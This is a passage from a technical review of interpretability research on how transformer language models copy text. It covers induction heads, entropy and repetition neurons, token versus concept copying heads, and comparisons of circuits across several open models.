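The control heads had little effect, so the response depends on induction heads, mainly head 5.1. The heads that matter most in the IOI circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, made a clear difference only when 5.1 was not working. Earlier research had found that 5.1 specialises in long repeated sequences, so a single repeated name in an IOI sentence may not trigger the same response. The experiment does not test this.

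### A signal that induction is under way

The induction heads might influence the neuron through the particular token they copy, or through a general signal that the text is repeating. To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues replaced an induction head's output with its average over the second copies, which keeps what the outputs share and removes what is specific to each token. When they did this to head 5.1, the activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to 8, whereas it fell to about 4 when the head could not do induction at all. So most of the head's influence on the neuron seems to come from a general signal.

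That signal alone is not enough to activate the neuron. Adding the same average output during the first copy, before anything had repeated, had little effect. The researchers suggest that later components may need a second signal from the duplicate-token heads, but they did not test this.

The induction heads' signal also reaches most of the entropy neurons indirectly. Stolfo and colleagues measured each earlier component's direct contribution to a neuron's activation by comparing the component's output with the direction the neuron reads. For five of the six entropy neurons, the largest contributions during induction came from head 11.8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. The induction heads' direct contribution was often negative, even though disabling those heads lowered the activation, so some component in between must reverse the sign.

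Unlike the other neurons, neuron 11.2870 receives a strong direct contribution from the induction heads. It is most active during the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be wrong. For instance, if "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier, a later "Mr." may refer to someone else. Head 5.1 raises the neuron's activation at the start of a repeated passage and lowers it afterwards, so the neuron reduces confidence in the copied token less as the match gets longer.

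Stolfo and colleagues also tested natural repetitions, using 1,000 web texts that each contain a six-token sequence twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it reduced the entropy by at most 20%. This figure is a better guide to short repeated phrases than the 70% figure, which comes from long, exact and immediate repetition that is rare in ordinary writing.

### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

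If entropy neurons lower a model's confidence in a copied token, they might also make it less likely to copy a false statement. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They sorted the answers into three groups: the one in the context ("Italy"), the one the model had learned in training ("France"), and anything else. Then they mean-ablated the entropy neurons, which make up at most 0.2% of the final MLP layer, and counted how many answers changed groups.

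| Model | All answers that changed group | From "anything else" to the context | From stored knowledge to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The last two columns give percentages of the answers that started in that group. The figures in parentheses are averages for 100 same-sized random sets of other neurons.

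Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In every model, ablating these neurons changed more answers than ablating at least 91% of the random sets of neurons, but it never changed more than 1% of answers. In four of the five models, most of the shift towards the context came from answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift from stored knowledge to the context. Phi-1.5 switched from a true answer to a false one, such as from "English" to "Japanese" as Kentucky's official language, in only 0.4% of the cases where it had relied on stored knowledge.

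The mechanism predicts a small effect. The models always gave their top-ranked token, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor keeps that token ranked first. The changed answers must therefore come from something other than uniform rescaling, such as the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits directly. These results provide little evidence about hedging, which would change the probability of "Italy" rather than whether the model answers "Italy".

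The replacement value also matters. When Tighidet and colleagues set the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B to an extremely high value instead of the average, 99.5% of the answers changed group. This shows what the neurons could do if pushed far outside their usual range, not what they normally do.

### Neurons that make copying stronger

Other MLP neurons may make the model more confident in a copied token. The most direct evidence comes from token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M. Stolfo and colleagues found that four of them became much more active on the second copy of a repeated passage. Clipping three of the four, including 23.417, raised the entropy more than clipping random neurons did. Clipping 23.417 also tended to raise the loss where the model was already predicting well and lower it where the model was wrong, the opposite of the pattern for entropy neuron 11.2378.

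Neuron 23.417 lowers confidence on ordinary text and raises it on repeated text, possibly because it lowers the scores of common tokens in both cases. This makes the prediction less certain when a common token ranks first, and more certain when a rarer, copied token is already ahead.

Repetition neurons may also adjust confidence in a copied token. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before and after a model began to repeat itself. They called the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons. Setting these neurons' activations to zero in new texts, from the point where the repetition began, reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25% across four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters.

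Adding 1 to the neurons' activations made more texts repetitive, although doing the same to random neurons also caused a lot of repetition. In an example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. This suggests the neurons promote copying from earlier text rather than just making the model repeat a word.

Hiraoka and Inui found most repetition neurons in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers. Induction heads are concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but not in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap in Gemma-2B does not show that the heads activate the neurons.

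### Removing heads and neurons together

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* looks for a connection between these neurons and heads by removing both from Llama-3.1-8B. Given ten labelled examples, the model had to label sequences as following a pattern or not. The table shows the drop in recall, the percentage of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly, over five tasks.

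| Components removed | Loss of recall on patterned sequences |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 1.5 to 7 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38 to 68 points |
| Top 3% of heads by prefix matching | 53 to 77 points |
| The last two groups together | over 90% in three of the five tasks |

The paper proposes a cascade in which induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. The results fit this, but removing two separate mechanisms that both support the answer would also do more damage than removing either alone. Showing a cascade would require disabling the heads and measuring the neurons' activations, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

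Recall on sequences without a pattern often rose after these ablations, so part of the loss may reflect a general shift towards the other label. The improvement the paper reports after removing three induction heads also applies only to sequences without a pattern, and recall on patterned sequences collapsed.

### Removing the MLP next to an induction head

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and, separately, the whole MLP in the same layer, then measured how much each change impaired the model's ability to continue a copied sequence. The MLP mattered more in five models and the head in three. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP lowered the paper's copying score by 2.16, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. In Pythia-160M, the drops were 0.65 and 1.65, respectively.

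These numbers are not enough to conclude that the MLP strengthens what the head copies, because zeroing a whole layer removes thousands of neurons and can disrupt later heads for many reasons. Saldaña Ulloa also did not compare the result with removing MLPs from other layers. Both effects were tiny in GPT-2 small, where removing the MLP changed the copying score by about 1% and removing the head slightly improved copying. Only three of the eight induction heads mattered significantly more than random heads, and the same three were the only ones that mattered more than the neighbouring MLP. In Pythia-410M, which contains one of those three heads, removing the MLP improved copying.

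### How the evidence compares

In models trained on protein sequences, MLPs at different depths may strengthen or weaken a copied prediction. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how such models complete repeated stretches of amino acids. Induction heads in the middle layers are the first components to promote the right amino acid. Later MLPs add to its score, and the final MLP seems to reduce confidence in it. These are average contributions to the output, so they do not establish that the later MLPs respond to the induction heads.

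The evidence for hedging is considerably stronger than the evidence for sharpening, at least in GPT-2. Stolfo and colleagues found that changing the induction heads affected neuron 11.2378, and that changing this neuron affected the entropy. Experiments by Baroni and colleagues independently support the route through the normalisation. For sharpening, only the experiment that clipped token frequency neurons measured confidence on copied text. It used a single model and did not trace the effect back to induction heads. The work on repetition neurons measured how often models repeat themselves or choose the right label, both of which can change even if the MLP does not amplify a token that a head has copied. A more direct test would hold the output of the copying heads fixed, clip the repetition neurons, and measure whether the logit of the copied token falls relative to the others.

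## Copying words and phrases of several tokens

Wang and colleagues used only single-token names in their IOI prompts, so copying one token gives the whole answer. Many words in ordinary text span several tokens. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", so the model has to produce all three tokens in the right order to repeat the word.

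A word split into several tokens, such as "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), can mislead an induction head that matches only the current token. After "windowp", the head looks for earlier occurrences of "p" and attends to the tokens that followed them. If the text also contains "lamppost", and the tokenizer splits it into "lamp", "p" and "ost", the head finds two matches, and "p" alone doesn't determine whether "ane" or "ost" comes next. Whole words cause the same problem. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "the", "San" and "New" can each have many successors within a single text.

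A model can avoid the problem by comparing more of the preceding text or by copying the word as a unit. There is evidence that models do both.

### Matching a longer prefix

The pair "window" and "p" has occurred only once before, so a head that compares two tokens finds only one full match. Comparing two tokens takes more information than the basic mechanism supplies. The key at "ane" must include both of the tokens before it, and the query at the second "p" must include the "window" before it. Heads in earlier layers can copy this information to those positions.

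Suppose each matching token adds $s$ to the attention score. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a position that follows a match of $m$ tokens receives attention in proportion to $e^{sm}$. With $s = 2$, "ane" gets 88% of the attention split between the two candidates and "ost" gets 12%. The share for "ane" rises to more than 99% with $s = 5$ and falls to 62% with $s = 0.5$.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend evidence from longer and shorter matches, and that the size of the attention weights sets the balance. With very large weights, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches of a fixed length. With smaller weights, it also gives some attention to shorter matches, which helps because long exact matches are rare. The proof works by constructing a suitable circuit, so it doesn't show that trained models have learned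 one.

Trained models seem to use matches longer than one token. In Redwood Research's replication with two-layer models, an idealised attention pattern was a closer substitute for the induction head's real pattern when it could match two-token sequences as well as single tokens.

### Causal scrubbing of an induction head

Causal scrubbing tests such an account more strictly. Researchers state which inputs to a component matter, then replace all its other inputs with values from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before.

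Researchers applied this method to a two-layer model without MLPs, using tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. An account scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss at 0.160 and 0% if scrubbing raises it to 0.213.

In the simple account, the query comes from the current token, the key from the previous-token head's record, and the value from the attended token. Each part scored better alone than all three did together. The table shows the scores as the researchers gradually broadened the account.

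| What the account allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also exceptions in the previous-token head's pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

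The simple account is weakest on queries, which evidently contain information about more than the current token. Letting queries include the last three tokens raised the total from 62% to 76%, which is consistent with the heads matching longer prefixes.

The rest of the improvement has other causes. First-layer heads alter each token's representation in ways the induction heads rely on, and the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it partly skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The 89% therefore measures how well a broad description of the inputs works, not how often the heads match several tokens. Scores were also lower when the researchers included all tokens instead of only those after which induction tends to help.

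### Heads that need a long prefix

GPT-2 small has induction heads that differ in how much context they need. Kissane and colleagues noticed this when they examined the autoencoder features most closely tied to heads 5.1 and 5.5. The features for 5.1 mostly responded to repetitions of at least two tokens.

They then tested the heads without the autoencoder, on random tokens with repeated prefixes of different lengths. With a one-token prefix, head 5.5 already gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token that should come next, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. With longer prefixes, head 5.1's attention to that token rose above 0.7, and the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit rose just as sharply. Head 5.5's direct effect stayed roughly constant.

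Kissane and colleagues also took natural examples of longer repetitions and changed one token so that only the last token of the prefix still matched. The average attention of head 5.1 to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. So head 5.1 almost stops doing induction when only one token matches.

This may explain why the IOI circuit relies on head 5.5 but not 5.1. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long, which a head like 5.5 can detect. For "windowpane", the two heads would be useful at different moments, because 5.5 responds to every continuation of "p", while 5.1 responds mainly to the one that followed "window" and "p".

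Induction heads are not specialized this way in every model. An earlier study of a two-layer model found long-prefix matching in both of the induction heads it examined. In a model with only a couple of induction heads, each may have to handle both cases.

Heads in larger models also attend more to tokens that follow longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the head's average attention at the same distance, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a longer match 4.6 times. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones.

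The second matching token therefore increases attention much more than the third. In the simple exponential formula, each extra token would multiply attention by the same factor, but here the factors are about 2.2 and 1.2. One likely reason is that a head's attention to a position cannot exceed 100%, so if it is already high after two tokens, a third cannot raise it much. Averaging over many heads could also hide an exponential pattern in some of them.

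Some of these heads also choose between earlier passages by their content. After "to pay the", for example, they copied "coach" from "to tell the coach" in the previous scene. Oskin looked at cases where 16 such heads pointed to the right continuation but a longest-match rule did not. In about four fifths of them, the two passages shared no text just before the current token. The comparison selects for short matches, so it does not show how common this behaviour is overall, but these heads clearly use more than prefix length.

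### Copying the word as a unit

Matching a longer prefix helps a model repeat exact text but is of little use for translation. The French for "potatoes" may take four tokens while the English word takes two, so the model cannot translate it one token at a time.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models copy text in two ways, one for single tokens and one for whole words. They took the idea from research on reading, in which psychologists distinguish between sounding out letters and recognising a word as a whole. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" because he could still access the meaning of a word but not its spelling.

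The researchers looked for both kinds of copying in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They call the heads that do the copying "token induction heads" and "concept induction heads". When they select heads by their causal effect on copying, they also call them "token copier heads" and "concept copier heads".

A simplified version of their test for concept copier heads goes as follows:

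1. In the clean prompt, "plum river desk windowpane" appears on one line and "plum river desk window" on the next. The model should now predict "p".
2. In the corrupted prompt, random tokens replace the whole first line, so the model has nothing to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output at the second "desk" in the clean prompt and insert it at the same place in the corrupted one.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "p" one position later, after "window".

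A head that raises "p" from "desk" has looked beyond the next token, perhaps because it carries the whole word. To find token copier heads, the researchers put random tokens in place of the word and measured the very next token instead. If $P$ is a probability in the corrupted prompt and $P_h$ the same probability after inserting the output of head $h$, the scores are

$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \big[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\big],$$

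$$\text{token copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \big[P_h(r_1) - P(r_1)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms of several tokens, and $c_2$ is the second token of one of these terms. $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of random token sequences, and $r_1$ is the first token of one of these sequences.

A head could also get a high concept copying score by copying arbitrary lists of tokens. To check this, the researchers measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. In all four models, the largest effect for random sequences was at most a third of the largest effect for real terms.

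Individual heads have small effects. The strongest concept copier head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as any other head did. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they do not show that any one head can copy a word by itself.

The two scores also measure effects on predictions at different positions. The token copying score uses the prediction at the position where the head writes, which the head can affect directly. The concept copying score uses the prediction one position later, which the head can affect only if a head in a later layer moves its output there. A head in the final layers therefore has little chance of a high concept copying score, whatever information it writes. This may partly explain why concept copier heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token copier heads were more scattered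 and more often in late layers.

### Where the two kinds of head attend

When "the windowpane" has appeared in a text and "the" appears again, token copier heads in Llama-2-7b attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept copier heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Earlier studies had found that models tend to gather information about a whole word or name at its last token, because that is the first position that can attend to all of its tokens.

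The pattern has many exceptions. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's token copying score and its attention to the next token was 0.63, and the correlation between its concept copying score and its attention to the last token was 0.44.

Few heads ranked near the top for both kinds of copying. Across all heads, the two copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. But the groups overlap. For example, head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score and also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept copier heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so some concept copiers may develop from token copiers.

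### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the two groups do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the first nine entries of a matching list, and asked for the tenth. The second list could repeat the words, change their capitalisation, translate them into English, or give synonyms or antonyms. In a nonsense version, both lists contained the same random tokens. The researchers then mean-ablated the heads with the highest scores of each kind. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows:

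| Task | Without token copier heads | Without concept copier heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Changing to upper case | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |

Either group of heads is enough to copy English words, but copying nonsense depends on one group and translation depends on the other. This pattern is stronger evidence than a single ablation because it rules out that one group just matters more or that one task is easier to disrupt.

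Without its top 32 token copier heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" became "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression with the same result, but the other three models made mistakes copying the same code.

The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because this number produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. The concept copier heads are also less reliable when the list is not already nearly complete. When OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b had to write out a whole list of English words after this ablation, they copied none of the words in the examples shown.

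### "Windowpane" by both routes

On ordinary text, both kinds of head can work on the same word. Suppose "in the windowpane" has appeared once, along with "lamppost", and the text has now reached "in the" again.

1. At "the", token copier heads attend to the earlier "window" and raise its score. Concept copier heads attend to "ane" and write a representation of the whole word.
2. At "window", token copier heads attend to the earlier "p". Later heads can also read the representation that the concept copier heads left at "the", and this raises "p" too.
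3. At "p", a token copier head that matches one token may divide its attention between "ane" and "ost". A head that matches a longer prefix chooses "ane", and the representation of "windowpane" favors the same token.

The researchers observed the attention in step 1, and the concept copying score supports the effect on "p" in step 2. Step 3 is an extrapolation, because the score stops at the second token of a word. It is also unclear how a concept copier head finds "ane" from "the". The key at "ane" would need to encode that the word ending there began right after an earlier "the".

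If the token copier heads failed, the model could still copy the meaning of "windowpane" but might write "window" instead. If the concept copier heads failed, it could still copy the word token by token, but it couldn't translate the word into French, because the French tokens aren't in the text.

### Meaning and spelling

Further experiments support the idea that concept copier heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the output of the top 80 such heads in Llama-2-7b while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the first word, but in Chinese, so the heads had supplied the meaning but not the language. Such a representation also makes it possible to match words that are related in meaning but share no tokens.

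In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the OV matrices of 80 concept copier heads and applied the sum to the model's internal vectors for words. They then tested analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China", which should give a vector close to "Beijing". The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The matrices of the token copier heads worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding", so the two kinds of head extract different information from the same vectors.

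Qwen3-8B shows a similar split, though the evidence comes from blocking attention between positions rather than selecting heads. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the model to repeat a name from the prompt. They blocked the surrounding words, but not the final position, from attending to the name. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but did not copy the exact name. For instance, it answered "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

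An induction head would have this difficulty because it needs the tokens after a name to record what came before them. But the intervention blocks much more than those records. In two of the five kinds of prompt, it made the final position attend less to the name, and the model often gave a wrong name or none. When He and colleagues restored that attention, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. Their results support a distinction between identifying the person and copying the exact tokens, but don't show which heads are involved.

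### Whether the routes are independent

In the Llama models, removing one group of heads disrupts tasks that largely survive the removal of the other, so the two routes can be called separable. Feucht and colleagues make the stronger claim that the routes operate independently, but several results count against it.

In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept copier heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token copier heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, although it still copied English words fairly well. The researchers have no firm explanation for this. They point out that Pythia-6.9b was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. This is hard to test with only four models, which also differ in other ways.

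The separation is also weaker for single-token words. When Llama-2-7b translated French words of one token, removing the concept copier heads harmed translation less than it did for longer words. Token copier heads may be able to help here because the next token is also the end of the word. Both kinds of head then attend to the same position, though they can still copy different information from it.

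Redundancy also makes the ablations harder to interpret. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to copy random tokens. Removing the larger group of components they belonged to eliminated almost all of that ability, although the other members had little effect individually. So when a model still copies English words without its top token copier heads, weaker heads of the same kind may be doing some of the copying. Those weaker heads could not copy nonsense in Llama-2-7b, but they may be enough for real words, because the model's knowledge of the language narrows the options.

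Separate mechanisms can compete for the same output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer is "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. It distinguished heads that retrieve the pronoun linked to the technician from heads that repeat the latest pronoun. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 heads of the first kind lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%. Copying the latest pronoun was spread over many more heads, but removing just one of them in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

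Trinley and colleagues interpret this as competition between concept copying and token copying. However, these may not be the same kinds of head as in the dual-route study, because they were selected with a different test and every pronoun was a single token. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the supposed concept copier heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

The routes also share parts of the model. Both must raise the scores of the same tokens, and the concept copier heads depend on later heads to carry their output to the next position. Some of those later heads could be token copier heads. The ablations cannot rule this out because they measured the model's answers, not whether removing one group of heads changes the other group's output. The evidence fits partly separate routes better than independent ones. The separation is clearest in Llama-2-7b on words of two or three tokens.

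## Do other models use induction heads in the same way?

A model can contain induction heads but use them for a different purpose than GPT-2 small does. Two models can also use them for the same purpose with quite different arrangements of heads and layers. The evidence that other models contain induction heads is much stronger than the evidence that they use or arrange them in the same way.

### Induction heads in billion-parameter models

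In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each 256-token test sequence contained a random pair of tokens once and ended by repeating the pair's first token. A head counted as an induction head if, from that last token, it gave the pair's second token at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Pythia and OLMo each had three such heads, and OLMoE had four.

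Removing these heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia, from 1.00% to 0.05% in OLMo, and from 4.80% to zero in OLMoE. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers did not lower accuracy in Pythia or OLMo, but it lowered accuracy to 1.30% in OLMoE, so the effect is less specific to these heads in that model. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads also lowered accuracy to nearly zero in all three models, as expected from the two-step mechanism.

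The models rarely got this test right to begin with. In OLMo, the number of correct answers fell from 20 out of 2,000 to one. Xu therefore also tested OLMoE on web text, at points where the next token had already appeared. Removing its four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

The number of heads involved varies between models. Two heads, 2.11 and 4.12, account for almost all of OLMo's performance on the artificial test, while accuracy in Pythia reached zero only after Xu removed 11 heads. Induction heads within a model also differ in which successor they attend to when a token has had several. Saanum (2025) found that some heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend to the earliest successor, some to the latest, and some to the one whose preceding context fits best.

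Models with the same architecture and training data can use different heads. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, on text that included a code word to recall later. A search for specialised heads found a different small set each time. In one run all four heads were in layer 0, and in the other five runs they were in layers 5 to 7. A head's number in one model therefore can't be used to find the head that does the same job in another.

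### Removing induction heads barely affects IOI accuracy

In the companion study *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether heads with the attention patterns known from GPT-2 small also matter for IOI in the same three models. Xu selected four groups of heads in each model: previous-token heads, induction heads, the five heads that most clearly attend from END to the correct name (the name-mover pattern), and the five that most clearly attend from END to the repeated name (the S-inhibition pattern). Xu then mean-ablated one group at a time on 500 prompts.

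| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads matters most in each model, and it is never the induction heads. Some of the smaller effects are doubtful, since removing random heads from the same layers in OLMo lowered performance by about 10 points on average, compared with 17 points for removing the heads that attend to the correct name.

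This result is hard to compare with the one from GPT-2 small because the two use different measures. Removing the induction heads from GPT-2 small's isolated circuit lowered the logit difference by two thirds, but the remaining difference of 0.97 still favored the correct name, so its accuracy might have held up too. For OLMoE's induction heads, Xu gives only the change in accuracy, which can miss large changes in logit difference. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left OLMoE's accuracy unchanged but reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

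Other heads may also have compensated for the missing ones. Xu did not remove duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name in parallel with induction heads in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the ablation removed only the three strongest of the 11 induction heads that contribute on the artificial test. The results show that these models can choose the right name without their strongest induction heads, but induction may still contribute.

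The previous-token heads make Pythia's case more puzzling, because removing them nearly eliminates correct answers, while removing the induction heads they feed lowers accuracy by one point. The same ablation of previous-token heads left Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so it does not damage the model generally. The previous-token heads may work through weaker induction heads, or through a route that does not involve induction.

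OLMoE's gain of 26 points without the previous-token heads must come mostly from producing a name more often, rather than from choosing better between the two names. The model already ranks the correct name above the repeated one in 99.6% of prompts, and most of its errors are function words or punctuation.

Attention patterns are also weak evidence of a head's role. An S-inhibition head and a copy-suppressing head can both attend from END to the repeated name, but the S-inhibition head changes where the name movers attend, while the copy-suppressing head lowers the name's score directly. Xu describes the OLMo heads with this attention pattern as lowering the score, which is closer to copy suppression than to what S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.

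Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI, since it ranks the correct name above the incorrect one in only 57% of prompts. But Xu appears to have tested a retrained version with the same architecture, because OpenAI's original ranks the correct name higher almost every time.

### Tasks that continue an earlier phrase

Induction heads matter more when the answer followed the same words earlier in the prompt. Xu tested this with prompts such as "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in". Removing the induction heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 17.6 points, while removing random heads raised it by 6. In Pythia, removing induction heads lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 7.6 for random heads. In OLMoE, removing either kind lowered it by about 6 points.

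Both cities follow "in", so a head would need to match the longer prefix "Mary lives in" to tell them apart. Heads that respond to longer prefixes may therefore account for the effect, though Xu did not test them separately.

The greater-than task involves heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small, but removing Pythia's induction heads lowered performance on the task by less than one point. Removing the five heads that attend most strongly from the end of the sentence to the first year's last two digits lowered it by 69 points. One head, 7.0, belongs to both groups, but Pythia's strongest induction head, 4.4, is not among the five. A head that performs induction well on random tokens does not necessarily contribute to every task with an induction pattern.

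### Concentrated and spread-out circuits

Models also differ in how many heads a task depends on. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%.

| Model | Heads removed: IOI | Heads removed: induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 |
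| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. Every head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, whereas several heads in Qwen2.5 share one set. Removing a shared set disrupts every head that uses it.

If that is the reason, the counts are not directly comparable. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so one removal could affect six heads, and six removals could affect 36, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

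Another problem with the IOI result for the larger Qwen models is that the single critical head is in layer 0. It cannot be an induction head of the usual kind, because no earlier layer could supply the previous-token record. Factual recall also collapses in these two models when their layer-0 heads are removed. Later layers often depend on how first-layer heads process the input, but the control in the IOI experiment removed a head from a middle layer. The result may therefore show that these models are sensitive to changes in layer 0, rather than that one head performs IOI.

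Whether Pythia-160M appears to have working induction heads also depends on the test. Venkatesh concludes that the model has none, because its predictions on his random sequences were worse than chance. On Xu's test, removing two heads lowered the model's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%.

Induction heads are even more concentrated in a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses all of a layer's keys and values into one short vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found that five of the model's 192 heads are induction heads, all in layer 12, with previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that the shared vector encourages induction heads to form together, but evidence from one model is not enough to establish this.

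Circuits with different layouts can share the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task in which the model is given "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". They drew the tokens from groups ranging from rare to common. The extracted circuits differed between groups, and also between repeated searches within one group. But connections found with one group worked for the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

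Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests separated the two mechanisms in these models. This kind of check works only within one model, because a component from Pythia cannot simply replace one in Qwen. Even a single model may use more than one circuit for IOI. Franco and colleagues traced the circuit prompt by prompt in three models and found that it changed with the structure of the sentence.

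### What frozen attention leaves out

Researchers can ask which properties of the text a model uses when it copies, instead of matching heads between models. Anthropic's work on its Claude models takes this approach. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which each cover one prompt. To build them, researchers replace the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute made of features. The nodes of a graph are the active features, and the edges show how much each contributes to later features and to the output.

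The method freezes attention weights at those the model computed for the prompt, which keeps these contributions simple to calculate. An attention head's contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ is $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$. Because $A_{ij}$ is fixed, the graph can show that a feature at $j$ changes what the head copies, but not that it changes how strongly the head attends to $j$.

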